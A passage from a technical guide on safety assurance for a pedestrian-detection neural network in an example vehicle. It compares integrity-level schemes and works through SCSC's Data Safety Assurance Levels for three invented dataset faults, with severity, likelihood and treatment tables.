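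The published version kept both features. The first objection has a partial answer, because the report tells developers to apply the usual concepts of risk reduction, which include a SIL or ASIL. A usage level therefore adds to the risk-based level and can't replace it. The second objection is harder to answer. The class shows whether someone has found a method, but it doesn't independently measure how difficult the technology is to assure. The class could also change even if the network stayed the same, if researchers developed a better way to verify it. Even so, asking a team to name its methods is useful. KAN also reported plans to base later technical specifications on the report, so the classification may become more influential than an example usually is.

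The network remains at usage level A1 for needless braking after the lidar channel is added, because the lidar does not help against that hazard, just as it did not when splitting the ASIL. The team could be tempted to claim the lower Level C because the network seems to qualify if the lidar can find every pedestrian by itself. Level C includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical.

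### MIL-STD-882E: grading the software's control over the hazard

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, grades software by how much control it has and how severe the harm could be. Under the definitions in slides from the US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR, 2021), a team gives the software a control category based on its autonomy, then combines the category with the severity of the possible harm to get a criticality index. The index determines the level of rigour, meaning the depth and breadth of analysis and verification the software needs.

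The standard has five control categories: autonomous, semi-autonomous, redundant fault-tolerant, influential (the software only informs a person, who makes the decision) and no safety impact. The index includes neither exposure nor the likelihood of failure.

The pedestrian network is autonomous, since nobody can step in when it misses someone, and the possible harm is catastrophic, which in this standard includes death. Together these give index 1, the most demanding. With an attentive driver, the network might count as semi-autonomous, but a catastrophic hazard still gives index 1. Under ISO 26262, by contrast, the same driver lowered the rating from ASIL D to C. An independent lidar channel could move the network into the redundant category and reduce the index to 2.

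That reduction removes almost no useful work for a learned component. Index 1, the highest grade, requires developers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2, the next highest, drops only the code analysis. For conventional software, this saves real effort but also reduces assurance. A neural network's code, however, is a short program that multiplies and adds numbers, and analysing it reveals almost nothing about which pedestrians the network will miss.

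Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the other tasks don't transfer easily either, because they rely on a specification, and an AI system's specification is often implicit or derived from examples.

US military guidance has been slow to fill this gap. MIL-STD-882E contains nothing on machine learning, although the Department of Defense has been working on a revision and on separate resources for AI. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the software safety authorities of the US armed services, explains what the ordinary software tasks involve. NAVAIR compares training an AI system with training a person, and suggests that both need the right training and expectations that state how likely success is. Stating that probability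 would bring back a number that the level of rigour was designed to avoid. This seems right for a learned component, because developers can measure how often it errs on a defined set of cases.

### Estimating the level a method can reach

The schemes above help a team decide how demanding its work should be. Klüver and colleagues instead estimate which SIL a given AI method and system architecture could reach. They built their model for machinery, where the highest level in the relevant standard is SIL 3.

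The model contains 44 requirements, including verification, robustness, quality of test data, explainability, hazard analysis and the number of redundant channels. Experts judged how fully a product must meet each requirement for SIL 1, 2 or 3, and described a fourth profile for products unsuitable for safety-critical use. A developer enters how fully a new product meets each requirement, and a small, transparent neural network compares these entries with each profile, using both a weighted score and the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. If the two methods disagree, the result is inconclusive.

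| Method being rated | Estimated level |
|---|---|
| Rule-based algorithm in a two-channel system | SIL 3 |
| Small deterministic network that explains its results | SIL 2 |
| Deep learning, with early work on explanation and hazard analysis | Inconclusive: SIL 1 by distance, unsuitable by score |
| Deep learning without explanation | Unsuitable |

The pedestrian network uses deep learning, so it would probably fall in one of the last two rows and reach SIL 1 at best. That is a poor result for a component that must meet the highest automotive level, even though there is no official conversion between SILs and ASILs.

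This result is weak evidence about deep learning, however, because the experts had largely decided it beforehand. Following a strict reading of IEC 61508, they gave machine learning and deep learning a value of 0 in the SIL 3 profile, compared with 0.4 for small explainable networks and 1 for expert systems that explain their results. A deep learning product scores badly partly because of that 0. The validation couldn't reveal this problem because it only checked that the model recognised the four profiles when they were fed back in.

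The small network's SIL 2 is more worrying. Klüver and colleagues report that the network did not meet the requirement for hazard and risk analysis at all, and only partly met the one for coding standards. It could still score well because strengths elsewhere can make up for a missing hazard analysis. A requirement with weight *w* and fulfilment *a* adds *wa* ÷ (1 + |*wa*|) to the score. With weights of at most 0.1 and fulfilment between −1 and 1, no single requirement can change the score by more than about 0.18, while the reported totals include 1.22 and 2.84.

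Under IEC 61508, nobody can know which SIL a function needs without a hazard analysis. Klüver and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consult a broad group of experts and that subjective influences may remain. Their model shows each unmet requirement, so it works better as a checklist than as a source of a SIL for a safety argument.

### What would change the result

Most of these schemes rate the pedestrian network as a demanding or doubtful case. Their agreement has limited significance, because they measure different things and a component that is autonomous, complex and potentially lethal will rate poorly on almost any scale. Changing one fact about the example at a time is more informative. In the table, "eases" means that the scheme would require less of the network or rate it more favourably.

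| Change to the example | AI-SIL | TR 5469 | MIL-STD-882E | Reachable-SIL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle never exceeds walking pace | Eases, if the assigned SIL falls | No change | Eases, if the severity falls | No change |
| An independent lidar channel can also trigger braking | Eases, if the assigned SIL falls | Still A1 for needless braking | May ease | Eases |
| Reviewers can follow the network's reasoning | No change, as the task is the same | May move from Class III to II | No change | Eases |
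| Better training data halves the miss rate | No change | No change | No change | Eases only if the developer raises an entry, such as robustness |

AI-SIL and MIL-STD-882E base their levels on risk, whereas TR 5469 bases its classification on the role of the AI and the available methods. A team could reasonably keep its ASIL as the measure of risk and use TR 5469's usage level and technology class to check whether it has methods that justify the claim. It should record these results separately, because if it merges them into one adjusted letter, an assessor won't be able to tell whether a B means a small hazard or a large one with a second channel.

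The last row is the biggest problem for using an adjusted level to judge how good a network is. A network trained on three hours of drizzle in one city and one trained on a year of rain in twenty cities have the same task, role and control over the brakes. AI-SIL, TR 5469 and MIL-STD-882E would therefore grade them the same, although the first is much more likely to miss a person in a dark raincoat.

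## Finding dataset faults and rating their severity and likelihood

If one network is trained on three hours of drizzle and an otherwise identical one on a year of rain, their assurance levels can differ only if the team grades the data too. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of safety engineers, academics and regulators, publishes a scheme for grading data. Its Data Safety Assurance Level (DSAL) runs from 0 to 4 and indicates how rigorously a team should show that its data has the properties on which safety depends. The team first looks for properties that the data has lost or might lose, then rates how much harm each loss could do and how likely that harm is.

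### The properties a dataset has to keep

Version 3.7 of the *Data Safety Guidance* (SCSC, 2025) lists 23 properties of data. The list covers any data that can contribute to an accident, including railway signal layouts and medical records, so some properties, such as whether someone can permanently delete the data, matter little for a pedestrian network. Version 4.0 (SCSC, 2026) adds a twenty-fourth property, clarity, for cases where the people who need the data may not know that it exists or where to find it.

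The first six properties below come from SCSC's list.

| Property | Meaning | How the example could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | The images show nobody in a wheelchair |
| Accuracy | Measured values are close to the true ones | Boxes around distant pedestrians are far larger than the people |
| Integrity | The data is correct and unaltered | A file conversion shifts every box sideways |
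| Consistency | All the data follows the same conventions | One labelling firm marks people sitting in parked cars and another doesn't |
| Timeliness | The data is as recent as its use requires | The images predate electric scooters |
| Traceability | Someone can link the data to its source | Nobody knows which city a batch of images came from |
| Representativeness | The mix of cases suits the operational design domain | A third of the driving is at night, but few of the labelled pedestrians are |
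| Independence | The test data shares nothing with the training data that makes the test easier | Neighbouring frames of one video are in both sets |

SCSC's table has no separate entry for representativeness or independence. The closest entry to representativeness is "fidelity", meaning how well data matches the real thing it models. Fidelity works for a nautical chart, where each rock is either in the right place or not. But in a set of street images, each image can match reality while the set contains the wrong mixture of streets. Independence is a relation between two datasets, so a team that checks each dataset separately can't detect a lack of it.

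Whether a dataset has lost a property depends on what the data is for. Loose bounding boxes, for example, would do no harm if the data were only used to count the people in a public square. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) argues that most work on driving datasets concentrates on size, sensors and benchmark tasks, and offers little on how to show that a dataset is safe. Its framework follows ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, and turns each property into a measurable requirement that a reviewer can trace back to a safety goal. Some requirements concern the labels, such as a minimum number of distinct objects or a mark showing how much of each object is hidden. Others concern the environment, such as country, weather, lighting and type of road.

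For the example vehicle, a requirement might be that at least a quarter of the labelled pedestrians appear at night. The exact figure is debatable, but without one nobody can say whether a dataset with only 3 percent at night is faulty. The share should also be calculated from distinct people, because at 30 images a second, one man waiting half a minute at a crossing is labelled 900 times.

### Four ways of looking for a fault

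A team can start from the data and ask what would happen if it were wrong, or start from the vehicle's functions and ask what data they depend on. One of these approaches may be enough for low-risk systems, but SCSC expects both for medium- and high-risk systems. It also recommends reviewing past accidents for every system.

SCSC's questionnaire for estimating the overall risk has eight questions. A plausible set of answers for the example gives 8 points for a possible death, 8 for public alarm and 12 for sole responsibility for the data. The questions on law, organisational maturity, use, complexity and interfaces add another 23. The total of 51 falls in the highest of the five risk bands, which starts at 48. At that level, SCSC expects a highly structured search, and the team must justify any shortcuts.

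A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from the data. A team from several disciplines takes one property of the data at a time and combines it with guidewords, much as the vehicle-level analysis did with functions. For the property of completeness, SCSC's guidewords are "loss", "partial loss", "incorrect", "multiple" and "insufficient". When the team applies "insufficient" to the training images, they should ask which pedestrians are scarce, and may find that those at night are. "Multiple" should lead them to ask whether the same scene appears more than once, and they may then find the near-identical frames.

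The guidewords help only if someone on the team can think of a failure that fits them. SCSC describes a HAZOP from 2020 in which the facilitator noticed that the team, using these guidewords, had missed some failures. The team had considered bad data that the system detected and rejected, but not what would happen if the rejections continued for a long time. Something similar could happen in the example if a quality filter discards dark, grainy images. Each rejection looks sensible, but after a year the filter has removed most of the night-time images.

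Fault tree analysis starts from the accident, which engineers write at the top of the tree and break down into causes. They join causes with OR if any one is enough and with AND if all are necessary. Suppose a vehicle hits someone at night because the network never learned to recognise people at night. This requires the training data to contain too few of them AND the team to release the network without finding out. The team could miss the problem because the test set also contains few people at night, OR because its frames nearly duplicate the training frames, OR because the team looked only at the average score. Near-duplicate frames mean the test data is not independent of the training data, a fault that is easy to overlook when starting from the network.

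Engineers have to check every AND for a shared cause, just as they did for the camera and lidar channels. If two conditions each have a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 100 only if they are independent. If the same drivers collected the training and test images, and they all stopped at six, one cause satisfies both conditions and the chance of both is 1 in 10.

A team can apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the steps that produce the dataset, such as collecting, selecting, labelling and splitting. For each step, the team writes down how it could go wrong, why, what the effect would be and which existing checks would catch it. At the labelling step, for example, labellers might draw boxes too loosely because the firm pays them by the image and small figures take longest to outline. The check might be a second person who looks at one image in twenty. FMEA suits faults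 like this, which arise at a definite step, better than faults like the missing night images, where every step may have worked as intended but nobody had the job of asking for them.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives, then ask when a control action would be unsafe. Here, the controller is a release manager who approves new versions of the network, and the feedback is the test score. Approving a version is unsafe if it misses people at night, but the manager will approve it anyway if the test score doesn't show the problem.

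The method is also useful after release. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which developers find wrong predictions or labels in production, relabel those images, retrain the network and release the new version. STPA would treat this as a feedback loop. If vehicles send back only images in which the network drew a low-confidence box, a pedestrian with no box will not cause an image to be sent. Retraining can then improve the network for years without correcting such misses. A separate source of feedback may help. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a "critic" model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles. The critic can flag a missed pedestrian only if it can detect that someone was there.

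### Rating severity

The scales below come from version 3.7 of the guidance, published in February 2025. Version 4.0, published in February 2026, moved this material to its second volume, where SCSC says the process "remains substantially the same". A team claiming conformance with version 4.0 should still check the tables in that volume.

The first rating is the severity of the accident the fault could contribute to. Each severity class also has an environmental equivalent, which isn't needed for the example.

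| Severity | Harm to people |
|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury or temporary discomfort for one or two people |
| Moderate | Minor injuries to several people, or one serious injury |
| Significant | Minor injuries to many people, or a few serious injuries |
| Major | Serious injuries to a number of people, or one death |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, possibly among the general public |

This severity scale depends on the number of victims, unlike the ISO 26262 scale for vehicle hazards, which makes faults in learned components harder to rate. A car that hits a pedestrian usually kills at most one person, which is Major. But every car in the fleet has the same network, so one dataset fault could kill several people in separate accidents before anyone connects the accidents, and that looks more like Catastrophic. The ratings below use the harm from a single accident because the team rated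 the vehicle's hazards the same way. Counting harm across the fleet is also defensible, and a team should record which method it chose.

### Rating likelihood

A dataset fault hurts someone only if the fault exists, it changes an output, nothing else catches the error, and the error leads to harm.

The probability that the fault exists describes what the team knows about the training set. A team might estimate a 30 percent chance that the set has too few pedestrians at night, but the set either has enough or it doesn't, and an afternoon of counting may settle the question. The other three probabilities depend more on conditions on the road, such as how often people cross unlit streets and how closely other cars follow.

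SCSC acknowledges that "likelihood" is an awkward word when there are no failure rates, and stresses that a DSAL is not a statistical measure. SCSC instead asks the team to judge five characteristics.

| Characteristic | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | An accident is very likely to follow from a known use | An accident could follow from a possible use | Every foreseen use could do harm only by a long, indirect route |
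| Dependency | The application relies on the data completely | It relies on the data indirectly | It relies on the data little |
| Prevention | Guarding against errors is difficult or impossible | It is possible | It is easy |
| Detection | Little or no chance that anything else detects an error | Some other people or systems check the data | Many other people or systems check it |
| Correction | Correcting or working around errors is difficult or impossible | It is possible | It is easy |

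These match the four conditions fairly well. Prevention is mostly about whether the fault exists, dependency about whether it changes an output that matters, detection and correction about whether something else catches it, and proximity about whether harm follows.

The overall likelihood is the lowest rating in any row that applies, although safety engineers normally take the worst case. Harm occurs only if every condition is met, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely condition. For example, if other checks catch an error 99 times in 100, the chance of harm cannot exceed 1 in 100, however directly the data controls the brakes.

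The reasoning fails if the team takes credit for a protection it doesn't have, so SCSC counts a row only if it is valid for the issue being rated. An error that would be easy to guard against doesn't get a Low rating until the guard is in place, and a detected error must lead to a response. The team should always be able to rate proximity and dependency, but the other three rows may not apply.

### Reading the DSAL

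The team looks up the two results in the matrix.

| Likelihood | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | DSAL0 | DSAL0 | DSAL1 | DSAL2 | DSAL3 |
| Medium | DSAL0 | DSAL1 | DSAL2 | DSAL3 | DSAL4 |
| High | DSAL1 | DSAL2 | DSAL3 | DSAL4 | DSAL4 |

As with the ASIL table, the levels in this table can be calculated by addition. If the severities are numbered from 1 to 5 and the likelihoods from 1 to 3, the level is their sum minus 3, with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 4 lowered to 4. One class of severity therefore counts as much as one class of likelihood, which is again a value judgement. A fault that could kill one person is rated at least DSAL2, even if the harm is very unlikely.

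The DSAL then guides the choice of countermeasures. A team can assign a DSAL to a single risk, a dataset or, in a simple low-risk system, the whole system.

### The three faults in the example

The ratings in this example assume that the vehicle relies only on its camera. They also assume that a count has confirmed all three faults and that the developers have not yet guarded against any of them. The numbers are invented, but a real team would have to make the same kind of judgements.

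**The training set has too few pedestrians at night.** About a third of the driving is at night, but only 3 percent of the labelled pedestrians are. The network could fail to detect someone crossing in the dark, and the vehicle could kill them, so severity is Major. The team rates proximity High because the network triggers the brakes without human intervention, and a fleet that drives every night will keep meeting people it detects poorly. Dependency is High because the network can learn about the night only from these images. Detection is also High because the test images come from the same drives and the developers only look at the overall score. A network could miss half the pedestrians at night and lose only about 1.5 percentage points on such a test.

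No prevention or correction measures were in place to rate. Counting night pedestrians before training would have been easy, but nobody did it, and the vehicle doesn't slow down after dark to compensate. The lowest applicable rating is High, and Major combined with High gives DSAL4.

**Loose boxes around distant pedestrians.** Labellers left a margin of about 10 pixels around people far from the camera. If one metre spans 40 pixels at a distance of 30 metres, the box extends 25 centimetres beyond the person on each side, making it twice as wide as a person half a metre wide. Someone standing safely at the kerb can then appear to be in the vehicle's path. If the tracking software calculates distance from the bottom of the box, a margin below the feet also makes the person seem closer. Both errors make the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

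The team therefore rates the harm from needless braking. It has already judged that serious injuries are fairly common in such accidents and critical ones rare. Because there may be people in two cars, it chooses Significant (a few serious injuries) over Moderate (one serious injury). Proximity is Medium because an accident also requires someone at the kerb and a driver following too closely. Dependency is Medium because the tracking software combines many boxes before the vehicle brakes. Detection is Medium because a second person checks one image in twenty and sends bad batches back. Correction is Medium because the error shrinks as the vehicle gets closer. At 10 metres, where one metre spans 120 pixels, the same margin is only 8 centimetres. Significant severity and Medium likelihood give DSAL2.

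This rating is uncertain because the test labels may be just as loose. Tests often count a box as correct only if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A tight box around a person 1.7 metres tall would measure 20 by 68 pixels, and the loose label would measure 40 by 88. The overlap would be 1,360 ÷ 3,520, or 39 percent, so a perfectly drawn box would count as a miss. Tuning the network to score better would then train it to draw looser boxes.

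**Near-identical frames in both sets.** The developers recorded video at 30 frames a second and randomly assigned 80 percent of the frames to training and 20 percent to testing. For a typical test frame, the chance that neither neighbouring frame went to training is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. So 96 percent of the test frames have a near-identical frame in the training set, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. Even at 50 km/h, the vehicle moves less than half a metre in that time. If the network misses 1 percent of pedestrians in scenes nearly identical to those in training and 6 percent in new ones, the measured miss rate will be close to 1 percent.

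This fault hides any dangers already in the network, including missed pedestrians, but adds none, so the severity is Major. Dependency is High, because the decision to release the network rests on the test score. Detection is High, because nobody else examines the split. Proximity is harder to rate. The team chooses Medium, because only the release decision lies between the false score and a dangerous vehicle on the street, but a rater could reasonably choose Low, because test images never reach the road and the route to harm is arguably long and indirect. Major with Medium gives DSAL3.

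| Judgement | Too few at night | Loose boxes | Near-identical frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property lost | Representativeness | Accuracy | Independence |
| Severity | Major | Significant | Major |
| Proximity | High | Medium | Medium |
| Dependency | High | Medium | High |
| Prevention | No guard in place | No guard in place | No guard in place |
| Detection | High | Medium | High |
| Correction | None in place | Medium | None in place |
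| Overall likelihood | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Result** | **DSAL4** | **DSAL2** | **DSAL3** |

If the team had counted deaths across the fleet and rated the first and third faults Catastrophic, the first would have stayed at DSAL4 and the third would have risen to DSAL4.

One fault can also affect another's rating. Suppose the developers add many night images to the test set and claim that detection for the first fault is now Medium, which would lower it to DSAL3. That claim would not be justified while the third fault remains, because the new images would also have near-duplicates in the training set. A register that lists and scores each fault separately makes this dependence easy to miss.

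The team could not use the lidar channel to split a DSAL the way ISO 26262 lets it split an ASIL. SCSC rejects this, partly because the dependency row already accounts for a second source. If an independent lidar channel could find the same pedestrians, dependency on the night images might fall to Medium and the first fault to DSAL3. The team would need evidence that the channel is independent, because networks trained on separate data can still make many of the same mistakes.

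### When raters disagree

The lowest-rating rule makes the result sensitive to a single optimistic judgement. Suppose all five rows should be High, and a rater has a 10 percent chance of marking each one too low. If those mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, and one is enough to lower the DSAL. Marking a row too high usually doesn't change the DSAL. Honest mistakes therefore tend to lower it, even without deadline pressure.

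Two raters can also disagree without either making a mistake, as with the proximity rating for the near-identical frames. Rating it Low gives DSAL2, which seems insufficient for the main evidence behind an ASIL D requirement. SCSC tells teams to compare DSALs with the other integrity levels in the system, which should catch this kind of mismatch, but its guidance offers no fixed conversion between the scales.

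Several people should rate each fault separately before they discuss it, then record the range of ratings as well as the final choice. Because the lowest row alone decides the likelihood, an assessor can save time by going straight to that row and asking what evidence supports it.

SCSC offers another way to combine the rows. Each row scores 2 for High, 1 for Medium and 0 for Low. A total of 0 to 2 is Low, 3 to 6 is Medium and anything above 6 is High. A variant multiplies each score by a weight first. In SCSC's illustration, the weights are 1.5 for proximity, 1.0 for dependency, 1.3 for prevention, 0.7 for detection and 0.5 for correction. Its sample fault has High proximity, Medium dependency, High prevention, and Low detection and correction. The weighted total is 6.6, which is High, while the unweighted total is 5, which is Medium. Under the default rule, the same fault would be Low if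 the detection or correction row applies. For a fault that could kill one person, High gives DSAL4, Medium gives DSAL3 and Low gives DSAL2, so the choice of rule can change the level even when the row ratings stay the same.

The three faults in the example vary less, but they do vary. Here a missing protection scores 2.

| Fault | Lowest applicable row | Simple total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
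| Too few at night | High, DSAL4 | 10, DSAL4 | 10, DSAL4 |
| Loose boxes | Medium, DSAL2 | 6, DSAL2 | 6.3, DSAL3 |
| Near-identical frames | Medium, DSAL3 | 9, DSAL4 | 8.5, DSAL4 |

Using totals is sensible because it stops one good row from cancelling four bad ones. But totals ignore the logic of the chain, in which a check that catches nearly every error should greatly lower the likelihood. In a total, such a check removes at most 2 points out of 10. Weighting can also produce a total, such as 2.5, that is in none of the published bands. The default rule seems better when the protections are well tested, and the totals are safer when the team is mostly guessing.

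### When the matrix ranks risks wrongly

Every risk matrix puts very different risks in the same cell, so it can rank two risks in the wrong order even if all the ratings are correct. SCSC attaches no numbers to its likelihood classes, so suppose Low means a chance below 1 percent over the life of the fleet and High means above 10 percent.

| Risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Result |
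|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle drives into a crowd | 0.9 percent | 20 | 0.18 | DSAL3 |
| A vehicle hits one pedestrian | 11 percent | 1 | 0.11 | DSAL4 |

The crowd has more expected deaths but gets the lower level, because the matrix puts 3 deaths and 20 deaths in the same severity category, and 0.9 percent and one in a million in the same likelihood category. The same reversal can happen when the numbers are left out, but then it's impossible to notice.

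The matrix also distinguishes poorly between the most serious faults. Each DSAL fills exactly three of its 15 cells, and the cells at DSAL4 range from a likely single death to a likely disaster. If a team's ten worst faults are all DSAL4, the matrix doesn't help it decide which to fix first.

It is reasonable to use a DSAL to set a level of rigour even if it doesn't put every risk in order, because there are only five levels and two risks near a boundary probably deserve similar work anyway. A DSAL is not suited to setting spending priorities, as when a manager sorts a spreadsheet by DSAL and spends the budget from the top down. For that job, the team should go back to the descriptions and estimate the actual harm, even roughly.

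### Why multiplied FMEA scores mislead

In traditional FMEA, the team scores each fault's severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then ranks the faults by the product of the three scores, called the risk priority number.

Suppose a dataset fault that could kill someone scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which multiply to 80. Another fault, which could at worst bruise a passenger, scores 3, 6 and 5, which multiply to 90, so it ranks first. If the team raises occurrence by one point for both, the first fault gains 40 and the second gains 15, which reverses the order, with totals of 120 and 105.

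Multiplying the scores is a problem because they only give an order. A fault with an occurrence score of 6 happens more often than one with a score of 3, but nobody has established that it happens twice as often, which multiplication requires. The product also looks more precise than it is. Three scores from 1 to 10 allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products, so unrelated faults often share a number.

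The FMEA is still useful, mostly for the rows that describe what can go wrong at each step and which check would detect it. A team can keep those rows and drop the multiplied score, sorting the faults by severity and then identifying which faults at each level have no working check. SCSC's totals have part of the same weakness because they add ratings that also show only rank order, though addition distorts the result less than multiplication.

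### Faults nobody can estimate

Even when the team has no idea how likely a listed fault is to do harm, the fault's severity limits the possible DSALs. A fault that could kill one person must have a DSAL of 2, 3 or 4, whatever its likelihood. For its questionnaire on overall risk, SCSC suggests choosing the middle answer or higher when the answer is completely unknown, and writing down why. If the team applies the same advice to likelihood, it should never rate an unknown as Low. For the pedestrian network, High is the more sensible choice, because underestimating the likelihood could lead to a death, while overestimating it would only mean some extra labelling.

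For some faults, a small experiment can replace the guess. Suppose two people independently check the same images for missing labels. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's 40, so she probably finds about half of all the missing labels, which suggests there are 60 in total. Together they found 50, leaving about 10 that neither person saw. This estimate is a better starting point than "Medium", although the true number is probably higher because both checkers tend to overlook the same hard cases, such as a dark coat in front of a dark hedge.

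Faults that nobody has thought of are worse, because they never get a row in the fault register. If no one on the team has ever seen a handcycle, the dataset may contain none, the HAZOP will miss the omission, and the register will look complete. No rating scale can solve this. SCSC's version 4.0 at least makes the problem explicit by requiring teams to consider how missing, hidden and obscured data affects safety, and to monitor the system throughout its life. For the example vehicle, that would mean investigating each near-miss with a kind of pedestrian that isn't in the register, and treating it as evidence of other gaps.

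### Tailoring the scales

SCSC generally answers such objections by saying that teams shouldn't apply its scales rigidly. A project may redefine severity and likelihood, combine them differently or use another matrix. Even if it changes nothing, the team should review the matrix and confirm that it suits the application. It must also record any customised approach in its data safety management plan, and version 4.0 requires a justification for each DSAL.

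The team in this example could tailor the rating definitions to count harm across the whole fleet, so that a fault repeated in every vehicle can be Catastrophic. It could define proximity for test data as the number of decisions between a wrong score and a vehicle on the road, which would settle the argument about the near-identical frames. It could also attach rough numbers to High, Medium and Low, so that raters who disagree can tell whether they disagree about the fault itself or only about what the labels mean.

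The danger of tailoring is that a team can adjust the scales until faults that are expensive to fix get low ratings. The team should settle its definitions before it rates anything, try them on a few faults whose importance everyone agrees on, and rerate the whole list if it changes them later. An assessor who finds a customised scale should rate the same faults on the default one. If the DSAL for the night images falls from 4 to 2 only because the definition of Medium changed, the team should justify the new definition.

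## Choosing dataset countermeasures for each level

Each of the three dataset faults in the example has a DSAL: 4 for the shortage of pedestrians at night, 3 for the near-identical frames in the training and test sets, and 2 for the loose boxes around distant people. The team now has to decide what to do about each fault and how much work is enough. SCSC provides tables of treatments, which are actions that reduce or control a risk. The tables show how strongly SCSC recommends each treatment at each DSAL.

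Besides work on the data, SCSC suggests redesigning part of the system, analysing the risk further or, in extreme cases, cancelling the project. The example vehicle could drive at 30 km/h after dark until the team has better data. With the same reaction time and braking, it would need about 11 metres to stop instead of 26, and a person appears more than twice as tall in the image at 11 metres as at 26. This would make the network's task easier but would not fix its fault.

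### How the treatment tables work

SCSC's first table lists 13 general measures, which may be enough for a system that is not highly safety-critical. Each measure is graded at each level as highly recommended, recommended or neither, so counting the grades shows where the work increases.

| Grade | DSAL1 | DSAL2 | DSAL3 | DSAL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly recommended | 3 | 3 | 12 | 13 |
| Recommended | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
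| Neither | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three measures are highly recommended at every level: documenting what the data is for and whether it is suitable, defining and tracing the requirements on it, and recording that it meets them. Ten of the 13 measures change grade between DSAL2 and DSAL3, but only one changes between DSAL3 and DSAL4. The earlier disagreement over the near-identical frames therefore matters, because rating their proximity Low gives DSAL2 and rating it Medium gives DSAL3.

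For highly critical systems, SCSC adds eight detailed tables with 107 techniques in total. They cover matters as different as system design, test data and the storage of paper records. These entries are from version 3.7 (HR means highly recommended, R recommended and a dash neither):

| Technique | DSAL1 | DSAL2 | DSAL3 | DSAL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration management (controlling changes) | HR | HR | HR | HR |
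| Review or inspection | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Ground-truth check against physical measurements | R | R | HR | HR |
| Error seeding (planting errors to test the checks) | R | R | HR | HR |
| Statistics-based sampling | – | R | HR | HR |
| Test data from a simulator | – | R | HR | HR |
| Independent check by another person or system | – | – | R | HR |
| Statistical profiling of test data | – | – | R | HR |
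| Test data made by informal means | R | R | – | – |

The table allows techniques marked with a dash, and SCSC asks teams to consider them too because they may suit some applications. An independent check probably has a dash at DSAL1 because it would be more work than the risk justifies, and informally made test data probably has one at DSAL4 because it is too weak.

Each row also lists the categories of data and the properties it applies to. A row is relevant if the data's category and at least one of its properties match. The example's test images clearly belong to the "verification" category. The training images are harder to place, but the team could call them "infrastructure", SCSC's category for data that configures a system, because they determine what the network does. SCSC also encourages users to add categories.

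Choosing too few properties can leave useful techniques off the list. The team recorded the loose boxes as a loss of accuracy. Only two of the 13 techniques in the data verification table, statistics-based sampling and the ground-truth check, apply to accuracy. If the team also records a loss of integrity, which includes data being correct, seven techniques apply. One of the five additions is review or inspection, which SCSC highly recommends at every level. An assessor who finds a surprisingly short list should first check which properties the team chose.

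No row mentions independence, the property that the near-identical frames lost. The team has to choose the closest property or go beyond the tables.

A team working to version 4.0 should take its entries from SCSC's second volume. To claim conformance, it must now satisfy each DSAL by reference to the tables, justify its verification methods, and identify and justify any data safety requirement it has not fully met. But SCSC treats the second volume as advice and allows other means of conformance, so the team must show that its work is sufficient for the level and can argue for a technique outside the tables.

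### What SCSC's machine-learning guidance adds

An appendix to version 3.7 deals with data for learned components. It has several recommendations that bear directly on the example:

- The team should measure how well the training data covers the operational design domain, for instance by counting known hazardous situations. The training data must cover every safety test scenario.
- The training and final evaluation data should have as little in common as possible. SCSC counts shared sources, environments, simulators, tools and mathematical models as things in common. (It calls the final set "validation data", which most machine-learning engineers would call test data.)
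- The training data should include realistic sensor degradation, such as the effects of ageing, temperature and poor weather.
- The safety argument should assess the quality and suitability of the training data.
- The developers need a process for extending the system when it meets a situation nobody anticipated.

According to the appendix, driving more does not reliably fill the gaps, because engineers design roads and vehicles to make the most dangerous events rare, and those events are too dangerous to stage. A team can use simulated or artificial images instead, but it then has to show that they are realistic. SCSC warns that adding many artificial rare events can make the network perform worse in ordinary conditions. If the example's team adds thousands of artificial night scenes, it should check that the network still detects people at noon.

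The tables specify how much work to do but mostly concern conventional data. The appendix covers the right subject, but SCSC does not grade its recommendations by DSAL. For instance, SCSC advises against common data in the two sets and leaves the team to decide whether separate streets are sufficient at DSAL2 or whether DSAL4 requires separate cities.

### Grading data work in Japan and in aviation

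The voluntary *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) starts from the component instead of the fault. The fourth edition appeared in Japanese in December 2023, but AIST lists its English translation as still to be published. The latest English version is the third edition, from January 2023. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) includes an appendix on the fourth edition in its English guidebook on data quality.

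In the third edition, AIST distinguishes external qualities, which matter to the people who use or meet the product, from internal qualities, which developers can work on directly. The external qualities are safety, AI performance, fairness, privacy and AI security. A team applies the guideline in four steps:

1. It identifies what the learned component has to do within the system.
2. It sets the level the component needs for each external quality, including safety.
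3. It derives the level needed for the internal qualities.
4. It carries out the requirements for that level.

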